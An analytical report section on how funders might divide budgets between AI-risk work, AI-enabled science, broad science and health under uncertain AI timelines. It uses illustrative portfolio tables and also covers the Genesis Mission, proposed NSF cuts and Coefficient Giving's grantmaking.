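A board *hedges* when it pays for some work that keeps its value in scenarios where the rest of its portfolio does badly. If it gives mostly to AI-risk work, for example, it might also fund a long scientific study in case transformative AI arrives late. To decide whether to hedge, a board that wants to do the most good on average needs to know how quickly returns diminish as it puts more money into one option. Uncertainty about AI timelines is not reason enough by itself, though people often treat it as if it were.

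### A worked portfolio

The values in this table are illustrative, not estimates, and show how much good each kind of spending does in each scenario, in arbitrary units. The last column is their weighted average, using the working weights of 25% for early arrival, 35% for middle and 40% for late.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-risk work | 10 | 6 | 3 | 5.8 |
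| AI-enabled science | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Broad science | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Health delivery | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

AI-risk work is worth most if transformative AI arrives early, because the world will have had little time to prepare. In that case, most results from broad science would come too late.

If returns are logarithmic, dividing the board's budget in proportion to the four options' expected values makes the next dollar do equal good in each, so AI-risk work gets 5.8/18.9, or 31%. With constant returns, the option with the highest expected value gets the whole budget. The next table repeats the calculation for other beliefs about the date, including the two alternative sets of weights from the first section.

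| Chance of early, middle and late arrival | AI-risk work | AI-enabled science | Broad science | Health delivery | With constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 35%, 40% | 31% | 24% | 24% | 21% | All to AI-risk work |
| 50%, 23%, 27% | 39% | 20% | 18% | 22% | All to AI-risk work |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 44% | 19% | 14% | 22% | All to AI-risk work |
| 5%, 20%, 75% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 20% | All to broad science |
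| Early arrival is certain | 59% | 12% | 6% | 24% | All to AI-risk work |
| Late arrival is certain | 15% | 25% | 40% | 20% | All to broad science |

Doubling the chance of early arrival from 25% to 50% moves only about 9% of the budget to AI-risk work, all of it from the two kinds of science. Health delivery gains slightly, because bednets keep their full value while science loses some.

For a funder that wants to maximise expected good, the case for spreading money comes from diminishing returns, not from uncertainty alone. With logarithmic returns, a board would fund all four options even if it knew the date for certain. A board that was very unsure of the date would still fund only one if returns were constant. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* gives the general reason: constant returns stay constant when averaged over uncertain outcomes, so the best plan is to put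 everything into the option with the highest average.

Constant returns also make the choice very sensitive to the forecast. If the board kept the ratio of middle to late arrival the same, it would give everything to broad science at a 12% chance of early arrival and everything to AI-risk work at 13%.

Most of these options are unlikely to have constant returns on 100 million dollars. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, guessed that once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a field like AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If returns diminished at that rate in all four areas, AI-risk work would get 33% of the portfolio, close to its 31% share under logarithmic returns. If ten times the money did eight times as much good in each area, AI-risk work would get 84%.

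Uncertainty still affects how the board should divide the money, and a poor division can be expensive. The next table assumes logarithmic returns and compares each portfolio with the best one for the actual arrival date. A figure of 79% means that a board that knew the date could have done as much good with 79% of the budget.

| Portfolio planned for | AI arrives early | AI arrives in the middle period | AI arrives late |
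|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival only | 100% | 78% | 49% |
| Late arrival only | 53% | 84% | 100% |
| The working weights | 79% | 98% | 91% |

A board that plans only for early arrival wastes the equivalent of half its budget if AI arrives late, and one that plans only for late arrival wastes almost as much if AI arrives early. With the portfolio based on the working weights, the loss is at worst equivalent to about a fifth of the budget.

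Some boards might want to spread their money even if returns were constant, to be sure of achieving something. With the values above, an equal four-way split would then do 19% less good on average than giving everything to AI-risk work. Karnofsky doubts that such caution makes sense for a charity. An investor who loses everything is bankrupt, but a foundation that backs a failed project has only done less good than it hoped.

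### Why a small funder may specialise

The worked portfolio does not account for other donors' spending. Suppose other donors will spend a total of 900 million dollars: 100 million on AI-risk work, 240 million on AI-enabled science, 350 million on broad science and 210 million on health delivery. Under the logarithmic rule, the next million dollars yields 5.8/100, or 0.058 units, in AI-risk work and less than 0.02 units in any other option.

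The board should therefore give its whole 100 million to AI-risk work. Even after that, the next million there would return 0.029 units. Giving everything to one area would make the field as a whole better diversified, because AI-risk work would still have only 20% of all the money, well short of the 31% that would be best for the field.

Now suppose two other foundations spot the same gap and put 100 million dollars each into AI-risk work before the board decides. The next dollar then does about as much good in AI-risk work as in AI-enabled science or health delivery, so the board should give about 42 million to AI-risk work, 32 million to AI-enabled science and 26 million to health delivery. Broad science still gets nothing because it already has so much funding. The best split has changed even though the forecast has not, so asking other funders about their plans can matter as much as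 reading another forecast.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* gives similar advice. The funder divides its own money among several causes because it is large enough to reach diminishing returns in each, but it thinks smaller donors can sensibly focus on one. Specialising also saves effort, since a foundation with a small staff will struggle to judge both virology proposals and AI evaluations well.

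### Has the field already bet on early arrival?

In his Forethought essay, Ord advises giving early arrival some extra weight, but he aims this advice mainly at governments, academics and civil society. He thinks specialists in AI risk, by contrast, have already hedged heavily against early arrival, and he suspects some have gone further and are betting on it. He isn't sure, because nobody can easily see the field's whole portfolio, and his evidence is mostly that he hears many more calls for quick projects than for slow ones.

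Ord argues for slow projects because some of them grow for years. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Ord could not follow what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was then trying to start. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Ord picked out these successes, and plenty of organisations founded at the same time must have achieved little. Still, his examples show that the best slow projects can be worth much more than a quick one.

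If transformative AI arrives late, the world will also have changed more by then. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one change of president, other companies may lead in AI, and China may be making its own advanced chips. Ord concludes that work aimed at late arrival should depend less on the people and companies that matter now. For example, people who learned to design tests for one developer's 2027 models could still be very useful in 2035, even though the tests themselves would probably be obsolete.

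A board that follows Ord's advice risks counting the same reason twice. The worked portfolio already gives AI-risk work 10 units in early arrival and 3 in late arrival, largely because the world is less prepared for AI that comes soon. If the board also raised the probability of early arrival from 25% to 50% as a precaution, it would move another 9% of its budget for the same reason.

Whether specialists are betting too heavily on early arrival depends on how they divide their money. Suppose the field spends 80% on quick projects and 20% on slow ones that produce results at the start of 2035. Suppose also that, timing aside, doubling the spending on either would do the same amount of good. Under the working weights, the slow projects keep 61% of their value, so the next dollar does 2.4 times as much good there as on quick projects (0.61/20 compared with 1/80). If the chance of early arrival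 is 60%, they keep only 30%, and the ratio falls to 1.2. The 80/20 split is invented, and Ord notes that AI-risk work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick projects. Ord also wrote before METR reported on Anthropic, and bets on early arrival have looked better since then. Even so, the board has some reason to ask other AI-risk funders which good slow projects they have turned down.

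### Projects that hold up in every scenario

If nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, an obvious response is to fund things that will be useful whenever it does. Sarma and colleagues recommend this, and their examples are mostly institutions: experts who understand AI systems, the capacity to test them, and forums where countries can coordinate. They contrast these with policies that depend on the date, such as strict near-term safety rules, which make sense only if AI arrives early, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if there will be time to react.

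They also describe a common argument for preparing early, that too little preparation could be disastrous while too much merely wastes some money. They warn that people can use this argument to justify almost any amount of spending. Spending too much has real costs, but they are hard to see because nobody can count the discoveries other researchers would have made with the same money.

Conrad (2026), who funds alternatives to meat, thinks transformative AI is at least 50% likely within six years. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, he suggests that funders outside AI ask what would hold their field back if research suddenly became much faster. AI might make cultivated meat far easier to develop, for example, but companies would still need regulators' permission to sell it, which makes work on regulation more attractive now. The same reasoning supports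 building trial networks.

As a precedent, Conrad cites health and climate funders who did little in 2023 and 2024 to prepare for a roughly 50% chance that Donald Trump would win the presidency. After he won, the government cut much of the aid and climate spending they relied on. This is a good example of funders ignoring a likely event, but we can't infer from it how much preparation would have saved. Conrad wrote the piece quickly and is about 70% confident in some version of his thesis.

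One reader asked why a funder who expects AI so soon would stay in another field. Conrad agreed that people should consider moving, but thought experienced grantmakers were usually better at funding the field they knew. That is a fair reason for an individual to stay, but a weaker one for a foundation, which can hire different people.

Conrad also wants funders to look for projects that would do 10 to 100 times as much good as their usual grants if AI arrived early. These projects are bets on early arrival rather than hedges, but they can still be worthwhile. If a project does ten times as much good as a normal grant when AI arrives early and none otherwise, a 25% chance of early arrival gives it 2.5 times the normal grant's expected value. The factor of ten is the weak point of the argument because Conrad gives no worked example to support it.

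A project that is equally valuable in every scenario can still be a poor choice. In the worked portfolio, health delivery has the same value on every date, but its expected value is the lowest of the four options. With constant returns, no set of probabilities would make it the best choice, because either AI-risk work or broad science always does better. A project worth 6 units in every scenario would beat all four options under the working weights, but it would lose to AI-risk work if early arrival were 50% likely. The board should therefore write down what a supposedly robust project would achieve on each date, since its value may be low on all of them.

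Robust projects have an advantage when board members can't agree on a forecast. A member who expects transformative AI in 2029 and one who expects it in 2060 can both support a malaria trial network without first settling their disagreement.

### Paying in stages

A *staged grant* pays for one part of a project and releases the rest after a review. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should prompt a review. Their suggestions include AI systems completing software projects that take people several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to reconsider plans that assume late arrival.

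They also think different decisions need different evidence. Funders should pay for defences against AI-designed viruses as soon as a model can design them, even if the company has not released it. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs in the labour market, provided the programmes to deliver it already exist. Long research programmes need steady funding, because stopping and restarting them whenever a forecast changes would waste much of the money.

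The worked portfolio shows roughly how strongly the board should react to a trigger. Suppose a trigger goes off in 80% of the cases where AI is about to arrive early, and in 20% of the others. Under the working weights, it has a 35% chance of going off. If it does, the chance of early arrival rises from 25% to 57%, and AI-risk work should get 42% of new spending instead of 31%. That change is substantial, but it does not justify cancelling everything else. If the trigger does not go off, the chance of early arrival falls to about 8%, and AI-risk work should get 25%.

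The main objection to triggers is that people rarely agree on what a trigger means once it has been met. Sarma and colleagues themselves advise against automatic "trip wires". AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests that the tests' designers expected to last for years, but no single result has caused a large change in policy. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a threshold has been crossed, because AI companies hold the best data on how much of their research AI does and may redact it, as Anthropic did. If progress is very fast, the evidence could also arrive too late to use.

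Staging also hurts the recipients, because a laboratory that might lose its grant next year can't offer good scientists long contracts. The board could reduce this problem by having triggers start a review rather than cut off payments, and by promising a year's notice before it withdraws support.

Health funders could also prepare for a clear warning that transformative AI is about a year away. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* separates "fast" programmes, such as pain relief, from "slow" ones, such as education, whose benefits continue for years. If AI were certain to arrive in a year and wipe out any later benefits, all the money should go to fast programmes. The essay therefore suggests preparing to expand those programmes quickly.

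Such a warning would have to be very reliable to justify a switch. In one of the essay's examples, the best fast programme does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much in total. If AI will arrive either in exactly one year or not for a very long time, the board should be about 79% sure that it is coming before moving the next dollar to the fast programme. A commenter objected that a funder who expected AI within a year should try to influence what happened, and that rushing money into short-lived benefits "almost seems like parody". This is a good objection, though some health funders may have no good way to influence AI in a year. Keeping a list of programmes that could expand quickly costs little, so the board might as well have one.

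### Mission hedging

A foundation can also hedge with its investments. Roth Tran's *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019) proposed *mission hedging*, or holding assets that rise in value when the problem a foundation works on gets worse. *Mission insurance* (2019), a summary from the American Economic Association, gives the example of an anti-smoking charity that owns tobacco shares. If the tobacco company wins weaker advertising laws, its shares rise and the charity has more money to fight smoking. If the company fails, the charity loses money but also has less work to do.

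For AI risk, the obvious asset to hold is shares in AI companies. Suppose the board plans to spend a reserve of 10 million dollars in 2031, and there is a 25% chance that AI will have moved fast by then. A dollar of AI-risk work would do three times as much good in that case. A diversified fund would grow the reserve to 12 million dollars either way. AI shares would grow it to 20 million if AI moved fast and shrink it to 9.3 million if it did not, which also averages 12 million. The money from AI shares would still do 22% more good on average, because there would be more of it when it is most useful.

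This works only if the shares rise when AI-risk work becomes more valuable. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* found little evidence of such a link. From 2008 to 2021, an index of computer-chip companies had a correlation of only 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, compared with 0.15 for large American companies in general. The essay takes 0.5 as an upper limit for a well-chosen set of shares. It concludes that most donors would do better to borrow money and invest it in a diversified portfolio, and its author is 70% confident that AI safety donors should not put their next dollar into mission hedging.

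These correlations are now dated, because in 2021 the leading AI developers were mostly parts of much larger companies such as Google, whose share prices depended on other things. Anthropic's listing gives donors a stock more closely tied to AI, but it hasn't traded for long enough to show how good a hedge it is. The essay also concedes that investors who can't borrow should probably do some mission hedging. That includes many foundations, so the essay's main argument is weaker for them.

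A better objection is that many people who fund AI-risk work already hold large stakes in AI companies. In the example, if fast progress made those donors richer and tripled the field's budget, the next dollar would no longer be worth three times as much, so AI shares and the diversified fund would do equal good. *When to diversify?* makes the more general point that a donor who invests in the same companies as like-minded donors will have the most money when they do too.

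The shares could also fall when the money matters most. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* suggests that AI shares would crash in many of the scenarios where AI goes badly. If the board's shares halved to 5 million dollars when AI moved fast and rose to 14.3 million otherwise, their average value would still be 12 million, but the reserve would do 19% less good than the diversified fund. A crash could also mean that AI progress had stalled, so nobody can be confident even of the direction of the hedge.

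Some people object to owning AI companies at all. AEA reports little evidence that one foundation's trades in existing shares affect a company's finances, although buying new shares at a listing gives the company money directly. A foundation that pays people to test Anthropic's models would also have a conflict of interest if it owned Anthropic shares. The board should keep its reserve in a diversified fund because of this conflict and because other AI-risk donors already have wealth in the industry.

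### Separate budgets for rival values

Board members may also disagree about what counts as doing good. One might care most about children alive now, and another about people who will live centuries from now. Coefficient Giving calls such sets of moral and practical assumptions *worldviews*. It practises *worldview diversification*, which means dividing its money among several worldviews that it finds plausible. It currently has four, which focus on measurable improvements in people's lives, preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals.

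Diminishing returns are again part of the case for hedging. Karnofsky imagines ten worldviews, one of which recommends grants five times as good as the others' grants. If ten times the money does only twice as much good, putting everything into the best worldview yields 10 units, while an equal split yields 5 from the best and 9 from the rest, or 14 in total. The equal split does more good as long as the best worldview's grants are less than nine times as good as the others'. Someone who thinks preventing extinction is thousands of times as valuable as anything else will therefore not find this a good reason to spread money.

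In Karnofsky's other argument, which does not require a common unit, people with different values don't yet know which of them will become rich. They might agree that whoever does will give some money to each person's favourite cause. If returns diminish as fast as Karnofsky guesses, someone who kept only a tenth of the money for their own cause would still do half as much good there, and the other causes would gain enormously. Most people would probably accept that bargain, although it is less clear why someone who never made it should feel bound by it.

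The main objection to separate budgets is that they can waste money. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that the budgets can imply inconsistent relative values, so a trade that neither side makes could benefit both. Suppose a 10-million-dollar disease surveillance project would save 1,000 lives in ordinary years and also help detect engineered viruses. The health team rejects it because bednets would save 2,000 lives for the same money. The catastrophe team rejects it because it is only 80% as good as the team's best AI-risk grant of the same size. Both would gain if the health team paid 4 million dollars and the catastrophe team paid 6 million. The health team would save 1,000 lives with money that would otherwise have saved 800, and the catastrophe team would get 80% of the value of its best grant for 60% of the price.

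Trades between teams can fix cases like this. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) considered treating worldviews as agents that could make deals, for example by moving money to whichever one had unusually good opportunities by its own standards. A seven-person board could do this informally, as long as each team sees the projects the other narrowly rejected.

Separate budgets make much less sense for disagreements about dates, which are factual. Suppose half the board puts the chance of early arrival at 60% and the other half puts it at 5%. If returns are constant and each half spends its own 50 million dollars, the first half will fund only AI-risk work and the second only broad science. If the board instead averages the two probabilities, it gets a 32.5% chance of early arrival and spends all the money on AI-risk work. Judged by those averaged probabilities, the separate budgets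 do 11% less good. With logarithmic returns, the two methods give almost the same portfolio, so the board would lose little and gain nothing by splitting the money.

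## What have governments and foundations chosen, and do their reasons hold?

Large funders have already had to divide money between AI and other work. Few publish probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive, but their budgets and deadlines give some idea of what they expect. The Trump administration is expanding AI-enabled science while asking Congress for deep cuts to science more broadly. Coefficient Giving has tripled its grants for technical AI safety and also raised its health spending.

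### Five billion dollars for AI in science

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy is connecting the supercomputers, instruments and data of its 17 national laboratories with AI models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gives the administration's reasons in a White House report, *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026). He argues that discovery has slowed even though research budgets have grown. He also warns that China now spends as much on research as the United States does, according to *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* (Chow, 2026).

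The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts research awards, funding calls, datasets and facilities from more than 15 agencies in its total. The initiative's first 278 projects belong to a much smaller Department of Energy call, although Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) describes the $5 billion as money for them. That call had $293 million available, or about $1 million per project, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. More than 5,000 teams applied, so fewer than one in 18 succeeded. The largest award, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), is $60 million over three years for a project that aims to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor.

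Much of the $5 billion may not be new money. Kratsios told a House committee that it would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that some of the mission's early awards came from programmes that had opened in 2024. The Department of Energy (2026) says outside partners have promised a further $800 million. Moving existing money can still be the right decision, but its value depends on what the agencies would otherwise have funded with it.

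Doubling scientific productivity within a decade would require growth of about 7% a year. That would come close to Ord's threshold for transformative AI, at least within American science, so the target fits middle arrival best. But the target is a goal, not a forecast, and it will be hard to check because the announcement gives no measure of productivity and Kratsios himself expects AI to make paper and citation counts easy to game.

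None of the 18 challenges in the Genesis announcement aims to prevent harm from advanced AI, although one would use AI to detect biological threats. Genesis uses AI to advance science, so the government still needs a separate budget for work on AI risk.

### What AI cannot speed up

Kratsios names three things that will limit AI's effect on science. First, physicists have many theories but lack the data to choose between them, and intelligence alone can't supply it. Second, cells take time to divide and equipment takes time to build. Third, journals, funders and regulators work as slowly as they did last century. He concludes that as thinking takes less effort, instruments and facilities will increasingly limit how fast science advances.

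In economists' terms, he is describing a low elasticity of substitution between AI and the rest of research. The table applies the earlier two-input example to his target, showing how much AI work would have to increase to double research output, depending on what happens to experiments, trials and people.

| Change in experiments, trials and people | AI work needed, elasticity 0.5 | AI work needed, elasticity 2 |
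|---|---|---|
| Cut by a fifth | No amount is enough | 3.7 times as much |
| No change | No amount is enough | 3.3 times as much |
| Raised by a quarter | 5 times as much | 2.9 times as much |

If AI easily replaces other inputs, the government could cut those inputs by a fifth and still reach its target with slightly more AI. But if Kratsios is right about the bottlenecks, the government can't reach the target without also paying for more of all the other inputs.

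Some of the programme does this. The NSF is putting an initial $380 million into laboratories that scientists can program remotely, and the Energy Department has funded 14 projects on robotics and automated experiments. Kratsios says new materials take about 20 years to get from the laboratory into use, and that automated laboratories could cut this to a tenth. The estimate seems optimistic, since manufacturers would still have to test a material and build factories for it, but even a much smaller reduction would be useful.

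He also makes a good case for using the government's buying power. Scientists who automate a laboratory can spend months getting different companies' instruments to communicate, because each company uses its own data format. The national laboratories buy enough equipment to demand a common standard, whereas a foundation that pays for one robotic laboratory has to accept what the manufacturers sell.

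Genesis's choice of problems is more worrying. Kratsios thinks today's AI works best where there are many possible answers, plenty of well-organised data and a clear way to score progress. Those are sensible criteria for an AI programme, but scientists who use AI already tend to crowd into subjects with plenty of data, and Genesis will probably add to this. Somebody else therefore has to pay for subjects that don't meet the criteria. In the United States, the NSF has often done so.

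### A request to halve the National Science Foundation

In April 2026 the president asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by 55%, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. The request would concentrate the remaining money on AI, quantum technology and Genesis, and close the directorate for social and behavioural science, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The foundation campaigns against such cuts, but its budget figures agree with press reports.

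The administration did not justify the cut with a forecast of early transformative AI, and only an extreme forecast would justify it. In the last section's worked portfolio, broad science gets 24% of the money when early arrival has a 25% chance. That chance would have to rise to about 81% for broad science's share to fall by 55%. The portfolio's values are illustrative, but even the November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues would probably not justify a cut this large. The cut also fits badly with Genesis, which aims to double productivity in a decade.

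A better defence of the cut is that the NSF wastes money. Kratsios says researchers often spend half their time on paperwork, and that some grants take nearly two years from application to award. If reforms abolished all of the paperwork and so doubled the research each salary buys, the NSF's 3.96 billion dollars would buy about 90% as much research time as 8.75 billion does now. If they abolished only half, the figure would be 68%. So even abolishing all of the paperwork would not fully make up for the cut, and the NSF could use the same reforms to get more research from its present budget.

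Kratsios also points out that American companies spend around 700 billion dollars a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education together. This could justify a smaller government role in product development, but it is a poor argument for cutting the NSF, which mostly pays for work that companies have little reason to fund. The administration's own guidance for the 2028 budget, published with the report, says that supporting such long-term research is the government's advantage over industry and tells agencies to give it a larger share of their budgets.

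The guidance and the cut could be consistent if the aim is to change who receives the money. Chow describes a plan to move a federal research budget of around $200 billion away from universities and towards individual scientists and new organisations. Some of the proposals could help, such as Kratsios's plans to give promising scientists longer grants, let a single reviewer rescue an unusual application, and set up units that run controlled experiments on how agencies award money. Clancy's arithmetic suggests that even a small improvement in how $200 billion is spent would be worth a great deal, whenever transformative AI arrives. These are reasons to spend the NSF's budget differently, but they don't justify halving it.

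Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, welcomes Genesis but thinks it cannot replace the NSF, and he wants the government to fund both. He says the NSF spent decades funding research that helped lead to today's AI, and that later advances may come from biologists, mathematicians or cognitive scientists (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

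Ramzanali is a political opponent of the administration, but his argument follows from Kratsios's own account of the bottlenecks. The NSF told Liu that its work and the Energy Department's are complementary. If so, a bigger Genesis Mission makes the NSF's research more valuable. The proposed cut of $4.8 billion is also 16 times the size of the Energy Department's funding call.

"Pay for both" is less helpful to a government that can't raise its total budget, because it would still have to decide whether the next dollar should go to a Genesis project or an ordinary NSF grant. Nobody has measured which does more good. The historical argument is also weaker than it sounds. The NSF's past support for AI shows that basic research can produce enormous benefits after decades, but AI may be able to do the work funded by a 2027 grant sooner than that.

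The European Commission has proposed spending more on both AI and other research. In July 2025 it requested 175 billion euros for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, for 2028 to 2034, nearly twice the current seven-year budget. That October, its strategy for AI in science launched RAISE, a 107-million-euro pilot scheme to bring together computing, data and researchers. National governments and the European Parliament decide the total budget and usually approve less than the Commission requests. Still, the Commission plans to fund AI-enabled science from a growing research budget, so it does not have to take the money from basic research.

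### What Congress has done so far

By 19 November 2026, Congress had not passed a full budget for 2027. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that in September Congress extended 2026 funding levels until 11 December. Both chambers have drafted bills that reject the president's figure for the NSF. The table also includes the State Department's global health account because it is one of the government's main budgets for delivering health services abroad. KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026) is the source for that account.

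| | 2026 level | House bill for 2027 | Senate draft for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $8.75 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.83 billion |
| State Department global health | $9.4 billion | $8.8 billion | $9.7 billion |

The House would cut the NSF by 20%, while the Senate would give it slightly more than in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports research on AI and quantum technology, but it also supports funding the NSF's core research and training scientists. All of the Senate's extra health money would go to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

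The final numbers may depend on when Congress sets them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and many of them would rather extend current funding again and settle the budget after they take over in January, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). A cut as deep as the one the president proposed therefore looks unlikely for 2027.

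Researchers may not receive money that Congress has appropriated. Kovac reports that in July, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and he said he did not know the details. The administration has also used pocket rescissions, in which the president asks Congress to cancel spending so late in the financial year that the money expires before Congress can answer. He tried this in September with $810 million, mostly for refugees. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, says pocket rescissions are illegal. The Supreme Court let a $4.9 billion rescission go ahead in 2025 without ruling on whether the practice was legal, according to Steptoe.

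### How a government differs from a foundation

The NSF trains scientists as well as paying for results. Graduate students learn to do research partly by working on its grants, so a cut in 2027 could leave fewer experienced researchers in 2035. Liu quotes a researcher at the University of North Carolina who says his department has recruited only three graduate researchers since 2024 because it lacked money. That limit on recruiting began before this administration took office, so the administration's cuts can't have caused it, but the example shows how quickly a shortage of money affects new scientists.

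The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives another reason to protect training. He argues that the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy will benefit most, even if its models aren't the best. Spreading AI takes people with the right skills and close ties between universities and industry. If he is right, the administration's wish to compete with China is a reason to keep funding universities.

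A government also can't quickly rebuild laboratories that it has closed or cut back. Suppose it spends 1 billion dollars a year on a group of laboratories, halves the budget for three years and then restores it all at once. It saves 1.5 billion dollars, but if the laboratories need five more years to train new staff and return steadily to full strength, the country loses research that would normally cost 2.75 billion. A government can keep its laboratories and still close them in 2031 if AI has made them unnecessary, but if it closes them in 2027 and AI is late, it may not have them back in time.

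Governments should apply that argument selectively, because it could justify protecting almost any existing programme. It is strong for specialist teams, rare instruments and long-running data collections, but weak for computer modelling that a new group could start within months, especially if AI will soon do much of the work.

Voters elected both a president who wants to halve the NSF's budget and the members of Congress who have refused. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) concludes that the agency has lost its standing with presidents over the past 20 years, while the congressional committees that set its budget have kept defending it. Widder has spent much of his career arguing for the NSF, but the two bills support his conclusion. Voters also influence which subjects governments choose. Genesis includes challenges on veterans' health and cheaper electricity,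 which are easier to defend at an election than research on a parasite that rarely infects Americans.

A foundation doesn't face elections and can promise a laboratory ten years of support, but it is usually much too small to replace the government. If the board gave its entire 100 million dollars to the NSF's researchers, it would replace only about 2% of the proposed cut. If Congress cut the NSF to 3.96 billion dollars, the next dollar in its fields would become about 2.2 times as valuable under the logarithmic rule. In the last section's example with other donors, a similar fall in broad science funding would raise the return on the next million dollars from 0.013 to 0.028 units. AI-risk work would still return 0.029 units after receiving the board's whole budget, so broad science would remain slightly behind.

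A foundation has better opportunities when grants are delayed. If the malaria team has won an NSF grant but the money is a year late, a small payment for salaries could keep the team together. The foundation should pay only when it expects the government's money to arrive, and it should ask for repayment once the money does. Otherwise officials may learn that they can delay grants without consequences for themselves.

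### Why Coefficient Giving tripled its safety grants

Coefficient Giving directed over 1 billion dollars in 2025, more than 50% above the year before. Its funding for technical AI safety rose from 46 million dollars in 2024 to 157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that better AI models had made useful safety experiments easier to run. Researchers had plenty of good ideas to test but lacked money and people.

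An increase this large needs a strong justification. If Coefficient were the only funder, returns were logarithmic and the opportunities had stayed the same, the next dollar would do only 29% as much good at $157 million as at $46 million. So either Coefficient was spending far too little in 2024, or the opportunities had improved a great deal. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, gives some support for both by saying the team had started slowly. The explanation is plausible, but it is too early to know whether the grants worked, and the number of grants is not evidence that they did.

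Berger also describes changing his mind about AI timelines. He spent most of his time at the organisation working on global health and US policy, and at first doubted that AI-risk work was as important or as likely to succeed as his colleagues thought. For several years he half-expected AI progress to slow, but it didn't, and he now admits that people who expected AGI soon have made better predictions than he has. He treats continued fast progress as the default, but notes that investors can create bubbles by assuming past trends will continue.

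This is a good reason to take early arrival more seriously. But as with Todd's comparison of forecasters, success at short-run predictions doesn't establish when transformative AI will arrive, and Berger gives no probability for any date.

Coefficient's plans suggest that he expects several more useful years. Coefficient spreads its AI grants across different possible futures, and has asked a senior employee, Claire Zabel, to build a team that prepares for transformative AI arriving early. But it was willing to let its AI giving grow slowly in 2026 if that allowed it to create organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. An organisation that reaches full size in 2028 has about two years to work before the end of 2030. Accepting slow growth in 2026 makes sense under the working weights, which give a 75% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2030, but makes less sense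 for someone persuaded by the November forecasts.

Berger's best example of a slow project is MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first class had five people. It now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its former students work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife works there. Like Ord, Berger chose a success, and some of those students would have entered the field anyway. A similar programme started in 2027 would also have much less time to grow.

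The letter describes a practical problem with the rule of equalising marginal returns, which Coefficient has long tried to follow. Berger says that many of its best grants became possible only after an employee recruited a founder or helped to set up an organisation. Coefficient could not have found those grants by comparing only the proposals it received.

For a funder in this position, staff time may be scarcer than money. Suppose an employee can spend a year either renewing existing grants, which would do 60 units of good, or setting up a new group that achieves nothing at first and then does 40 units a year. The new group will have done more good by the end of its second productive year, unless transformative AI has made its work useless by then. If transformative AI will arrive early, the funder therefore has a reason to put more staff time into existing organisations, even if its budget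 stays the same.

### A small bet on health after transformative AI

Coefficient Giving's health programme has responded to AI on a much smaller scale. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* acknowledges that most of Coefficient's work on health and economic growth assumes a future fairly like the past, and offers 10 to 30 million dollars to help change this. That is 1 to 3% of Coefficient's 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations, which it has raised from 175 million dollars to 1 billion.

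Coefficient considers several possible futures for this money. In one scenario, AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, and approving and distributing treatments become the main obstacles. In another, AI makes the world rich enough to end poverty, but nobody has arranged for poor people to share the gains. In a third, AI closes off poor countries' usual routes to growth, and their governments lose the taxes that pay for health care.

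The call seeks projects that prepare for AI. It excludes those that simply use an AI tool to improve health or education, which Coefficient funds separately. A grant of under $100,000 might pay an experienced drug developer to work out which stages of drug development AI would leave as bottlenecks. A grant of more than $1 million might fund a new organisation to look for ways to run trials faster and more cheaply, for example by using mobile-money records to measure whether a programme raised incomes.

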